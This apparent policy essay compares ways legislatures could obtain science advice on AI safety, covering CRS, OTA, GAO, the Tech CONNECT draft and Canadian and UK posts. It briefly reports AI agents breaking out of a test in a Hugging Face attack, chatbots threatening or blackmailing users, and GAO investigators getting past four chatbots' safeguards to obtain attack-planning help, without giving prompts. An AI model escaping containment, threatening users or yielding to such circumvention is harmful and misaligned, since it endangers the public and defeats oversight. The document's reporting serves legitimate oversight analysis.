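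CRS is the counterexample, because it gives confidential help to nearly every member's office and committee each year, whatever their party. It can do this partly because it answers privately and leaves members to decide what to do with the answer, whereas the Academies published a conclusion that one side disliked. The privacy does mean that nobody outside can check the advice. AI safety has also been less partisan than climate change so far. A shared adviser could probably win both parties' trust if the post existed before positions hardened, and party experts could still argue about policy.

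### Whether AI tools could do the job instead

Members can already get advice from AI tools on their phones, which cost less than a human adviser. At a House Administration Committee hearing, Representative Greg Murphy said an AI tool gave the answer "probably not" when he asked whether it should replace the Congressional Research Service.

CRS has been trying AI on a narrower task, summarising bills. It has a backlog of summaries, mostly for bills that never reach the floor, and over two years it tested six models on about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the committee that less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*. She asked for a recurring $1.6 million for more specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and developers.

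The result is a reason not to let a chatbot brief a committee unchecked, but it is weak evidence on whether AI could replace an adviser. Donfried didn't name the models, and AI changes a lot in two years, so some of the results may come from systems that nobody would choose now. She gave one figure for all the results, though the best model may have done far better than the worst. She also didn't say how many first drafts by CRS's own staff would have passed. If editors send back half of those drafts, 3% is still terrible, but the gap is smaller than if all of them pass.

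Summarising a bill is also a different task from advising. A model summarising a bill has the full text and must describe it faithfully in the house style. An adviser has to judge evidence with important parts missing, and to know when a company hasn't published the test that would settle the matter. A model could fail CRS's test because of its style and still explain a capability test well, or write perfect summaries and miss the flaw in a study. CRS also tested whether models could produce finished work, not how much faster an analyst would work by correcting a model's draft.

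Representative Julie Johnson sensibly concluded from the figure that policymakers can't have "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. But FedScoop doesn't report any member asking which models CRS had tested or how people would have scored. A science adviser would have given members those questions before the hearing, so the episode is better evidence for the first premise than for the third.

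CRS plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, and one or more of them may do well. But on AI safety, relying on even a very accurate model would raise a conflict of interest, because the companies that build the best models are the ones the law would regulate. A member might, for example, ask a company's chatbot whether that company's tests are adequate. Representative Morgan Griffith raised a similar worry about partisan answers. Asking several companies' models would help, though they may all miss the same problems. For now, the tools look more useful as aids to an adviser than as a substitute for one.

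### Whether understanding changes what legislatures do

The fourth premise has the least support. Tudor and Warner want Congress to have more expertise, but they accept that it more often uses technical analysis to justify a position than to form one. They think expertise has more influence where the parties can work together, and that they can do so on many committees dealing with science. Researchers have run trials to test whether research changes lawmaking, but none settles whether an AI safety adviser would change it.

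The premise doesn't require that better-informed lawmakers regulate more. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, was better placed than most members of Congress to get scientific advice. She opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. She and other members wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, arguing against the bill on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

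*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that there is a danger in that reasoning because the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and a disaster without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The Challenger space shuttle exploded on its tenth launch, after nine successes had reassured its engineers. A legislature that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect the risks that are hardest to study or that companies prefer not to discuss.

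Casper and colleagues then separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as food law might ban an ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, much as food law might require a nutrition label. They concede that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. For process rules they think it's a reason to hurry, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers all produce the missing evidence at low cost. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the UK had adopted one of them by February 2025, when it already had its AI institute.

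They also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' delaying tactics. They print Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike because a demand for evidence reads the same whether the speaker is denying good evidence or pointing out that there isn't much yet. The tobacco industry was disputing harms that researchers had documented, whereas honest specialists still disagree about loss of control over AI.

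One article that Casper and colleagues criticized was a 2024 piece by Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found its milestones too vague to guide anyone. They also pointed out that five of the 17 had ties to AI businesses that the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several start-ups. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong.

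All 17 returned to the subject in July 2025 with three new co-authors, and this time they listed outside interests. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and themselves named tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. The 2024 article had called for model testing and incident reporting but, according to Casper and colleagues, gave regulators no particular role in either. In the new article they were more definite, arguing that governments should speed up the production of evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more to the public, monitoring harms after release and legally protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

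The two sides now want much the same process rules, but they still differ over emphasis and thresholds. Bommasani's group wants lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with, say, a search engine. Casper and colleagues expect estimates of future marginal risk to stay speculative, so a legislature that insisted on them might never act. They also defend using computing-power thresholds to trigger paperwork, arguing that the worst outcome is some unnecessary forms. Bommasani's group warns against relying absolutely on such thresholds.

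In 2025 Bommasani's group counted AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence. A year later the Hugging Face attack, a real break-in, supplied much more. Waiting does sometimes produce evidence, but Casper and colleagues are concerned with who is harmed in the process.

An adviser could easily make the problem worse. Any honest summary of AI safety evidence will repeatedly use the word "uncertain", and a member who wants to delay a bill could quote it. The claim that the evidence is weak would do far more damage coming from parliament's own scientist than from a lobbyist. An adviser who works from published studies would also inherit the bias in what companies publish. The people qualified for the post may already have taken sides. Bommasani, for instance, was also first author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which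 came from a working group that engaged with Newsom after his veto.

An adviser asked only to rate the strength of the evidence will mostly give members reasons to wait. Members have more to act on if the adviser must also explain why evidence is missing, who could supply it and how long that would take. Suppose a bill bans the release of some models and requires companies to report incidents. The adviser could tell the committee that the evidence for the ban is thin, and that the reporting duty would help to show within a few years whether a ban is needed. Opponents could still vote against the reporting duty, but they could no longer give the lack of evidence as their reason.

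## Posts built around a single adviser

Several proposals would give the adviser's job to a single person. The posts would cover science in general, so AI safety would be one subject among many. Two of the proposals are for the US Congress and one was for the Canadian Parliament, but none of the posts exists. The UK Parliament has created a post specifically for AI, a part-time academic lead, which began in 2024.

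### NAPA's eminent scientist

In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) recommended enlarging CRS and GAO and adding an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. It preferred this to enlarging the two agencies alone or creating a new agency.

The adviser would be an eminent scientist respected in government, universities and industry. House and Senate leaders would jointly appoint the adviser, whose office would be in the Capitol. NAPA suggested starting with about $5 million and up to ten staff, plus the cost of advisers for individual committees.

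Much of the office's work would be helping major committees find and interview their own science advisers, whom it would then pay and lend to the committees. NAPA compared these advisers to the lawyers that every committee already has. With central funding, a chair would not have to give up another post to make room for a scientist. A chair would also find it harder to punish unwelcome advice, because the chair would not control the adviser's salary.

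The office would also commission outside experts to study upcoming issues. It would publish a report on these issues every year, which is not often enough for AI safety.

The adviser would chair a council of CRS and GAO staff to stop the agencies duplicating each other's work, but could not give either agency orders. After two years, an independent organisation would review the arrangement and consider whether to bring all of Congress's science support under the adviser. That change would make the small office more like the new agency that NAPA had advised against.

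### The Tech CONNECT Act

The most detailed attempt to write this post into US law is the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) released in July 2026. Congress set up the commission to study how biotechnology affects national security. The draft keeps NAPA's name for the office, which would cover all of science and technology.

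No member of Congress had introduced the bill by 22 July, when NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts* page still listed it as a discussion draft, and no later introduction is known. A sponsor would first have to correct a wrong cross-reference. One clause gives congressional leaders 90 days to carry out "paragraph (2)", which covers removing the adviser. NSCEB's two-page summary confirms that the deadline is meant for the appointment.

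The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who by custom is a senior member of the majority party, would appoint the adviser for a renewable five-year term. They would have to choose from six people whom the House Administration and Senate Rules committees had recommended, three from CRS and three from GAO's science office. The adviser would then pick a deputy from the other agency. The draft requires "fitness" for the job but no particular scientific qualification.

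The internal shortlist differs greatly from NAPA's plan. NAPA wanted someone with a reputation outside Congress, who could call the head of a laboratory and expect an answer. CRS and GAO may have nobody who has tested an advanced AI model, but their staff know how bills are written and are used to working for both parties. They might also be easier to recruit. The draft sets the adviser's pay at level III of the scale for senior federal officials, and AI companies offer packages that Congress "couldn't possibly match", according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

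The shortlist has another advantage in AI safety, because many of the field's best-known people have worked for an AI company, taken money from one or campaigned against one. A career analyst would probably have done none of these. The shortlist would also limit what one party could do with the appointment. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January they will normally hold both offices that make the choice, but they could appoint only one of six career staff. On balance, an insider who can hire outside specialists looks like a safer choice for this field than a famous scientist, but only if the office has money for the specialists.

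The draft doesn't specify any. It also moves or drops several of the jobs that NAPA gave the adviser.

| Feature | NAPA's proposal (2019) | Tech CONNECT draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's background | Eminent scientist, known across government, universities and industry | Employee of CRS or GAO's science office |
| Committee advisers | Office helps to hire them and pays them | Office helps to hire them, committees employ them |
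| Studies of coming issues | Annual public report from the adviser's office | GAO's job, under a companion draft |
| Link with CRS and GAO | Council that the adviser chairs | Deputy from the other agency |
| Budget | About $5 million, plus committee advisers | No figure |
| Independent review | After two years | No provision |

The companion draft, NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would authorise $13.4 million a year over ten years for GAO's science office. GAO would scan for coming issues and could hire AI specialists. NSCEB's proposal therefore gives GAO the money and most of the analysis. If Congress passed only the Tech CONNECT Act, the gap in horizon scanning that NAPA found would remain.

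According to NSCEB's summary, the adviser would pass most questions to CRS or GAO and do extra research only when a question fell outside their remits. The draft bill has no such limit. Any member or committee could ask for "education or an assessment" on any matter in science or technology, and the office would have to provide it. The adviser could accept help from CRS and GAO but could not demand it. With 535 members able to ask and no stated budget, the office would soon need rules for choosing between requests, which the draft leaves the adviser to write.

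The office would hold monthly briefings for members and staff, with contributions from "leaders in technology industries". In the summary, NSCEB adds academics to the speakers and says the briefings would be off the record. It gives their subject as the latest "innovations and opportunities", which leaves out risks. Congress already hears a lot from industry. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, and that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap in members' knowledge of AI. A company scientist might admit more off the record than at a hearing, but no outside expert could check the claims afterwards. The adviser could reduce this problem by inviting an independent tester to each briefing on AI.

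The adviser could also accept unpaid staff and reimburse their travel. A retired professor or an engineer on leave from an AI company could be very useful on these terms, but the draft has no rule against the company continuing to pay the engineer's salary. NSCEB does add the office to the congressional bodies covered by federal laws on conflicts of interest, lobbying by former officials and financial disclosure. Several of these laws would list the office straight after OTA, which they still name. The draft doesn't specify whether an unpaid volunteer would count as an employee under these laws.

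Its most useful provision for AI safety may be that the head of a federal agency would have to give the adviser any information the adviser requested, unless a law prohibited it. For example, the adviser could request the results of the government's own tests of a new model. Companies hold most of the evidence, but they would have no such duty.

The adviser would have no power to award research grants. This removes one possible reason to favour a laboratory's results, since the office would not have funded them.

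The removal provision is the weakest part of the draft. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by resolution, without giving a reason or consulting the other. A five-year term would include at least two House elections, and a new House majority could replace an adviser whose assessments it disliked. The draft also lets the two chambers remove the adviser together by concurrent resolution, but that adds little when one chamber is enough. Requiring both chambers to agree would protect the adviser much better.

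### Whether a lone adviser could survive

The earliest objection to the office NAPA proposed was political. Yuri Beckelman was then deputy chief of staff to Representative Mark Takano, who was trying to revive OTA. At an event for NAPA's report in November 2019, Beckelman said that a science adviser's office would be "much less defendable" than an OTA with a bipartisan board, according to Thomas. He argued that the members on the board would defend OTA, as would the people who used it. He also thought NAPA should not be deciding what Congress could defend.

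Beckelman's employer had a rival bill, and a bipartisan board didn't save OTA in 1995. His point about users applies to both designs, since members of both parties would also be grateful to a single adviser who had helped them. But he was right that a board gives some members a personal stake in an office. The two leaders who appoint a single adviser may have left Congress by the time the adviser needs defending.

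NAPA replied that Congress would find a small advisory office easier to create than a new agency. Its own scores hardly support this. NAPA graded each option high, medium or low, and gave both the adviser's office and the new agency "medium" on feasibility. On viability, which included political durability, the adviser scored "high" and the agency "low". NAPA reasoned that Congress could pass laws without a new technology agency, which would therefore be vulnerable when budgets were tight. But Congress could pass laws just as easily without a science adviser. NAPA based the adviser's high score mainly on the idea that a small office could adapt to members' changing needs and avoid duplicating other agencies' work.

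The adviser isn't obviously cheaper to start. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, slightly more than the $5 million NAPA suggested for the adviser, not counting any committee advisers. Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so it could revive OTA with funding alone. The adviser's office would also need a new law. But a revived OTA would probably grow much larger, so the adviser should cost less in the long run.

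Congress has since created neither. It dropped the $6 million from the final spending act, and FedScoop reported that Takano's latest bill arrived with only about two months left to pass it. The cheapest option needs no new law, because any committee that can find the salary can hire a scientist now, but that scientist would depend entirely on the chair. If Congress wants an adviser for all members, it could meet Beckelman's objection by having a small bipartisan board appoint the adviser.

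### Canada's science officer

The Canadian proposal had much stronger protection for the adviser. In December 2013, Kennedy Stewart, an MP, introduced a bill to create a Parliamentary Science Officer. He complained that policymakers often ignored scientific evidence and that federal scientists could not share their research freely (openparliament.ca, 2013). He tried again in February 2016 with *Bill C-217* (House of Commons of Canada, 2016).

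Before appointing the officer, the government would have had to consult the leader of every recognised party and win a vote in both Houses. The officer would have served a single seven-year term, and so would never have had to please anyone to be reappointed. The government could have removed the officer only for cause, and only if both Houses asked. Candidates would have needed a doctorate, a record of peer-reviewed research and fluent English and French. The officer would have earned as much as a Federal Court judge and could not have held another paid job.

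Any MP or senator could have asked the officer to assess the evidence on a proposal before Parliament, including what remained uncertain, and the officer could also have started work without a request. Government departments would have had to supply data, with exceptions such as cabinet secrets, and the Federal Court could have ordered them to comply. Every report would have gone to the public immediately, and the officer could have published findings that embarrassed ministers without losing the job.

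But Stewart wanted more than an adviser. According to openparliament.ca, he called the officer an "independent science watchdog", and the bill included checks on whether departments let their scientists work and speak freely. This gave ministers a reason, largely unrelated to advice, to oppose the post. Neither bill reached a vote, according to myparliament.ca's *Bill C-558* (2013) and *Bill C-217* (2016). Private members' bills often fail whatever their merits, so these failures are weak evidence of how MPs would receive a narrower post.

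On AI safety, the Canadian officer would have had the same difficulty as the American adviser, because the right to data covered government departments but not companies.

### The UK's part-time leads

The UK Parliament introduced its version of the post without a special law. Its Thematic Research Leads are academics who work in Parliament three days a week and keep their university posts, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads*. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began with three leads in January 2023 and expanded to eight in autumn 2024, according to Research Live's *New thematic research leads for parliament named*.

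One of the eight leads covered AI and digital technology. Loughborough University announced that Varuna De Silva, its reader in machine intelligence, would hold the post until 2026. A lead is closer to a go-between than to a chief scientific adviser in a government department, although the university made that comparison. POST created the scheme partly because academics struggled to reach Parliament. Of the 1,162 academics it surveyed in 2017, 57% had little confidence that they could engage with Parliament successfully, according to Times Higher Education's *Embedded inside Parliament, influence of academics grows*. NAPA had been more worried about whether members could use the information they received.

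Public research funders pay most of the cost. The Economic and Social Research Council funded the three pilot posts, according to Research Live's *Academics to join UK parliament*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder that includes the council, funded the larger group. Each two-year post could cost up to £250,000, of which UKRI covered 80%, or at most £200,000. Universities normally pay the rest. The lead for business, economics and trade received £194,072, according to the University of Southampton's *Parliamentary Secondment*.

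This costs Parliament little, but its AI specialist depended on a public body that answers to ministers and also funds AI research. Parliament has some safeguards. According to the University of Worcester, applicants for the next round must be politically impartial and may have to give up a conflicting interest for the full two years.

The next leads, including one for AI, start on 1 April 2027. If De Silva's two years ended on schedule in September 2026, Parliament had no AI lead when Byrne's committee questioned the companies in October or when Burnham read out AISI's letter in November. Under the Tech CONNECT draft, the deputy would take over during a vacancy.

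### A question on Monday, a vote on Thursday

Suppose a committee is considering a bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents. An amendment would exempt any model whose safeguards had withstood outside testers for 40 hours, and its sponsor cites one company's model that passed such a test. On Monday the committee asks whether the test supports the amendment, and the vote is on Thursday.

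A good answer would fit on one page. The test shows that these testers, with their methods, needed more than 40 hours to get past the safeguards. After release, thousands of users will have months to try, and some may be better at it. The test also covers only one kind of failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test without a user tricking them into it, so a model could pass the 40-hour test and still cause a similar incident. The adviser should conclude that the test gives the exemption little support. Members might still want the exemption for other reasons, such as the cost of reporting, and the adviser should leave that choice to them.

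NAPA's design would probably produce this answer fastest. The committee's science adviser would already know the bill and could read the company's results on Monday afternoon. The central office could supply the name of someone who tests safeguards professionally, and the adviser could answer members' questions in person by Wednesday. A committee that had never hired an adviser would be worse off, because NAPA left quick answers to CRS, which takes between an hour and three weeks to respond.

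Under the Tech CONNECT draft, the committee could send its question directly to the adviser, who could lend the committee a staff member until the vote. The draft sets no deadline for an answer. The adviser could ask a federal agency for any tests it had run on the same model, but the agency's lawyers might need more than three days to decide what they could disclose. The amendment's sponsor could separately ask the same question. The adviser should give everyone the same written answer, though the draft doesn't require it. Takano's rival bill sets a 14-day deadline, MeriTalk reported, so an answer could arrive 11 days after the vote.

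Canada's officer would have had to publish the assessment at once, so the committee could not have asked basic questions in private first. If the assessment had come out on Wednesday, the company could have pointed out a mistake before the vote, and both sides could have quoted whichever sentence suited them. The officer's power to demand data would not have helped, because the company held the test results and the power did not extend to it.

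In the UK, the lead might be working for their university on Monday. The University of Worcester says the grant for the 2027 posts pays for travel to Westminster on only three days a month, so much of the help may come by phone or email. The lead would probably find a specialist for the committee's staff and suggest what to ask, such as how many testers took part and how much the company had told them about its safeguards. If the specialist replied on Tuesday, members could have a good answer before the vote. Otherwise, they would have to vote with their questions unanswered and only the company's account of the test.

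## Assessment offices and embedded experts

An adviser working alone can explain one test within days but can't spend a year studying how AI agents will affect hospital security. Some legislatures have set up assessment offices for studies of that length. For daily help, many also use embedded experts, who usually leave after a year or two. Almost all experience with these offices and experts comes from science in general rather than AI safety.

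### How OTA produced a study

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked mainly for congressional committees. A committee chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board or its director could also start one. Any other member of Congress had to persuade one of these people to request or start a study.

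OTA's board consisted of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and the director, who had no vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the board set the office's policies, appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director early. Neither party could win a vote without support from at least one member of the other.

From fiscal 1985, Congress capped OTA at 143 employees, so the office relied heavily on contractors. It brought them in early to help its staff and an outside panel define the question. Stakeholders also took part, and outside experts reviewed the draft. The process could take 18 months or more. OTA produced about 750 publications, counting background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, its last full year.

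The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out options and left the choice to Congress. In 1980, Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers, called taggants, to explosives so that police could trace a bomb from its debris. Manufacturers argued that taggants were expensive and didn't work, while police, airport officials and scientists each knew part of the answer. The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* describes how OTA pulled the existing evidence together and concluded that taggants could help investigators but that there were real doubts about their safety and cost.

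Congress then rejected the requirement. The New Republic argues that members no longer had to take the manufacturers' word for it. That may be true, but the manufacturers had been lobbying for this outcome, so it is weak evidence that the study influenced Congress.

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find out who was leaking secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that a polygraph could detect stress but couldn't reliably tell whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked the plan, and later drew on the same findings when it restricted polygraph tests by private employers. Disputes about AI tests are often also about whether a result supports the claim based on it. A company may claim that a model is safe because it refused every dangerous request in a test, but the test shows only that it refused those requests. The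 polygraph example comes from The New Republic, which was arguing for OTA's revival and so had reason to choose cases in which OTA did well.

OTA's founding law is still in force, and two of its provisions would matter a great deal for AI safety. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and this power isn't limited to government departments. A revived board could therefore demand a company's unpublished test results, which neither the adviser in the Tech CONNECT draft nor Canada's proposed science officer could have done. But OTA may not run its own laboratories or test facilities, so it would probably have to hire an outside evaluator to check a company's results.

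### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), praised its staff but argued that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could do the same work. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving OTA into CRS with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. The House voted for a transfer, but the Senate's appropriators objected that the two bodies worked too differently and that a merger would badly damage CRS, and the transfer never happened.

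Senator Daniel Inouye warned at the time that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. He was closer to the truth than Packard. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, after Congress had set aside up to $500,000 for a trial, and had completed only 16 by 2019. If the agencies had been duplicating OTA's work, they would not have needed seven years to produce their first assessment.

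The complaint that OTA was slow is harder to dismiss. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's staff partly made up for this by giving briefings, testifying and writing shorter papers while a study was under way. But an 18-month study of AI could be badly out of date even if it were finished on time. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold during the study.

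Some OTA reports stayed useful for years. After someone posted anthrax to news organisations and a senator in 2001, lawmakers turned to OTA's 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction. Anthrax had hardly changed in those eight years. AI changes much faster, and an eight-year-old report on it would now predate ChatGPT by four years.

Critics also accused OTA of bias, mostly over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In 1984 OTA published a sceptical paper on the plan by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, generally praised OTA's quality control but claimed that one of OTA's divisions had put discrediting the plan ahead of objective analysis. Experts from the programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review it,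 and they advised against withdrawing it.

Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said decades later that OTA had simply reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Holt may well have been right, but the verdict would have been more convincing if the reviewers had included a supporter of the programme. An office assessing whether AI could escape human control would also have to choose reviewers, and it would do well to include both someone who doubts the risk and someone who worries about it.

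The request system made suspicion of bias more likely, however fair the studies were. Democrats held the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so a Democrat chaired every House committee that could ask for a study. OTA's evenly divided board could make sure that it treated a question fairly, but most of the questions from the House still came from Democrats.

Yuri Beckelman, the congressional aide who preferred OTA to a lone adviser, thought its board members would defend it. But half the board was missing in 1995 because the House never formally appointed its members for that Congress, and the senators had to serve alone until OTA closed.

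A second closure also suggests that having a board does not guarantee an assessment office's survival. The Flemish Parliament in Belgium had an assessment institute with members of parliament and outside experts on its board, and abolished it as of 2013. Flemish members had a more direct connection to their institute than most American legislators had to OTA, but not enough of them wanted to keep it.

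### The offices that exist now

Several European parliaments have kept their offices. The UK has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), and Germany's Bundestag has the Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). France has the Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST), and the European Parliament has the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). The speeds in the table are approximate.

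| Office | Who sets the agenda | Who writes | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science team | Committees and members, plus studies that GAO starts itself | GAO's staff, with advice from outside experts | A day for quick advice, three months for a two-page summary, one to two years for an assessment |
| POST | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Staff and doctoral students on placement | Several months for a four-page note |
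| TAB | The Bundestag's research committee | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and its partners | A few months for a short paper, one to two years for a full study |
| OPECST | The leadership of either house, or a committee | Deputies and senators | About a year for a full report |
| STOA | A panel of members of the European Parliament | Mainly universities and other contractors | Several months to more than a year |

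Germany was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer. TAB could work that quickly because the Bundestag already had a long-term contract with the institute in Karlsruhe and didn't need to recruit anyone. It also wrote a short background paper instead of a full assessment. The paper could explain how language models worked and what people might use them for, but it was too early for good evidence on their effects. Publishing a short paper early is sensible for a new technology, provided that someone updates it.

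French legislators write OPECST's reports themselves. In November 2024 it published one on AI after ChatGPT, written by a deputy and two senators from three parties, including the far-right National Rally and the Socialists. They interviewed specialists and agreed on a set of recommendations, whereas OTA would have declined to make any. Legislators who have spent a year questioning researchers can explain the subject to colleagues better than an outside report can. They are also politicians, so a reader can't assume they would have published a finding that embarrassed all three parties.

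POST published a note on AI's policy implications in January 2024. For its notes, POST usually interviews people from universities, companies, government and campaign groups, then sends the draft to outside reviewers. STOA contracts out most of its research. For example, a law professor at the European University Institute and a colleague wrote its 2020 study of how EU data protection law applies to AI. A contractor can know a narrow subject far better than a permanent generalist, but may not be available when a committee has a follow-up question two years later.

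### GAO's science team

GAO has come closest to combining an assessment office with an adviser on call. Its science team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Between 2019 and early 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments, 53 two-page summaries called Spotlights, and 67 audits of federal programmes. It can also start an assessment without a request, as it did in 2023 with one on fusion energy for four committees and eight members who had shown an interest.

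The GAO team also gives informal advice, sometimes within 24 hours. In 2024 it handled more than 90 of these consultations for over a dozen committees and more than 20 members. Over 2023 and 2024, GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills, not all about AI. In one case, they worked with a committee's staff for six months on several important AI bills before the committee voted on amendments. This gave Congress something close to what supporters of a legislative science adviser want, without the need to create a post.

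GAO concludes that it has substantially closed the gaps that the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) found in 2019. This is a self-assessment, written at the request of Congress, which decides GAO's budget. The figures support part of the claim. Three months for a Spotlight is a big improvement on the six to eight months that one Senate staffer waited just to get a study started. But most of the figures measure GAO's output, not whether members understood an issue better afterwards, and about 20 members is a small share of 535.

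GAO's AI work has been broad, but its treatment of safety is uneven. In April 2025 it published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment, from false answers to the water that data centres use. According to FedScoop's *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI’s human, environmental risks*, the assessment named loss of control as a possible risk, but its examples were of a system threatening users with blackmail or claiming to spy on them. Such threats are alarming, but AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister about a different problem, systems that people can no longer oversee, so a member who read only GAO's assessment would have had little idea why researchers were worried.

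The assessment did identify the underlying problem with the evidence, which is that developers don't disclose some important technical information. GAO said this made it hard to make definite statements about risk. It suggested that policymakers could encourage companies to use existing government frameworks, such as GAO's own. This is a mild option, as one would expect from an agency that has to serve both parties.

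In May 2026 GAO's science team began an assessment of AI and cybersecurity. Its questions include how AI has changed what attackers can do and what difficulties defenders have in using it, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, a listing by EPTA, the network of European assessment offices. The subject is well chosen, since the Hugging Face attack came two months later. GAO planned to finish during 2026, but even on that schedule it will need to check the early chapters against newer models before publication.

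### When GAO tested the models itself

Most assessment offices review others' evidence, but in the spring of 2026 GAO investigators produced their own by covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the audit, and GAO published it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

The investigators randomly assigned two systems to a scenario involving mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems put up some resistance, such as refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from every system in less than 12 hours. They then combined this information with other sources and their own experience, and checked what they safely could with experts. GAO judged the resulting plans largely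 viable. It withheld the prompts and did not reveal which system produced which result.

GAO's tests are useful AI safety evidence from a body that answers to Congress and sells no AI. They show that determined investigators could get round the safeguards of four widely used products. MeriTalk describes no comparison group working without AI, so the tests don't show how much the products added to what the investigators could have done with a search engine and their own expertise. Rishi Bommasani's group would call this addition the marginal risk. GAO also accepted Anthropic's points that the tests captured one moment, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support a ranking of the systems.

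Hassan drew a stronger conclusion, saying that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that an AI-planned attack was a matter of time unless Congress acted. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). A science adviser on her staff could suggest asking at that hearing whether the companies have since blocked the methods that worked and whether GAO will repeat the tests with a comparison group.

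The audit began in December 2025, and the report came out about 11 months later, at least five months after the tests. That is faster than a typical OTA assessment. But companies update their models every few months, so some of the systems GAO tested had probably changed before the report came out.

### The bills of 2026

Two proposals would change these arrangements. H.R. 10946, the bipartisan House bill of 29 October, would revive OTA under a new name. NSCEB's draft Tech FUTURES Act would leave technology assessment with GAO and make its science team permanent by law.

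The House bill is meant to fix three of OTA's old problems. Any member or committee could get technical help within 14 days without the board's approval, though the board would still have to approve major assessments. According to MeriTalk, the board would have to balance the number of assessments requested by each party as far as practicable, and publish a count submitted by the director every year. The office could bring in scientists and engineers from universities or industry for up to a year.

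The balance rule addresses the old complaint that one party chose most of the questions. But it is crude, because one party could request five studies of AI disasters and the other five studies of farm drones, and the count would be even. Some AI safety questions matter to both parties, and the board could handle these better by approving joint requests, which would give each party a reason to work with the other.

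The 14-day limit would be popular with members and hard to meet. The bill specifies no funding, though FedScoop reports that the most recent amount sought was $6 million. That would pay for 22 people at about $268,000 per full-time position, the average in GAO's latest budget request. If every member asked one question a year, each person would have to answer about 24, on top of the long studies and the search for emerging trends that the bill also requires. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that a modern equivalent of OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year.

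Experts on one-year terms could keep the office up to date, since someone who tested models last month knows things that a permanent analyst can't get from published papers. But an engineer who arrived in January and took until March to learn how Congress works would have only nine useful months. An 18-month assessment would also outlast a one-year term, so the office would need permanent staff to provide continuity.

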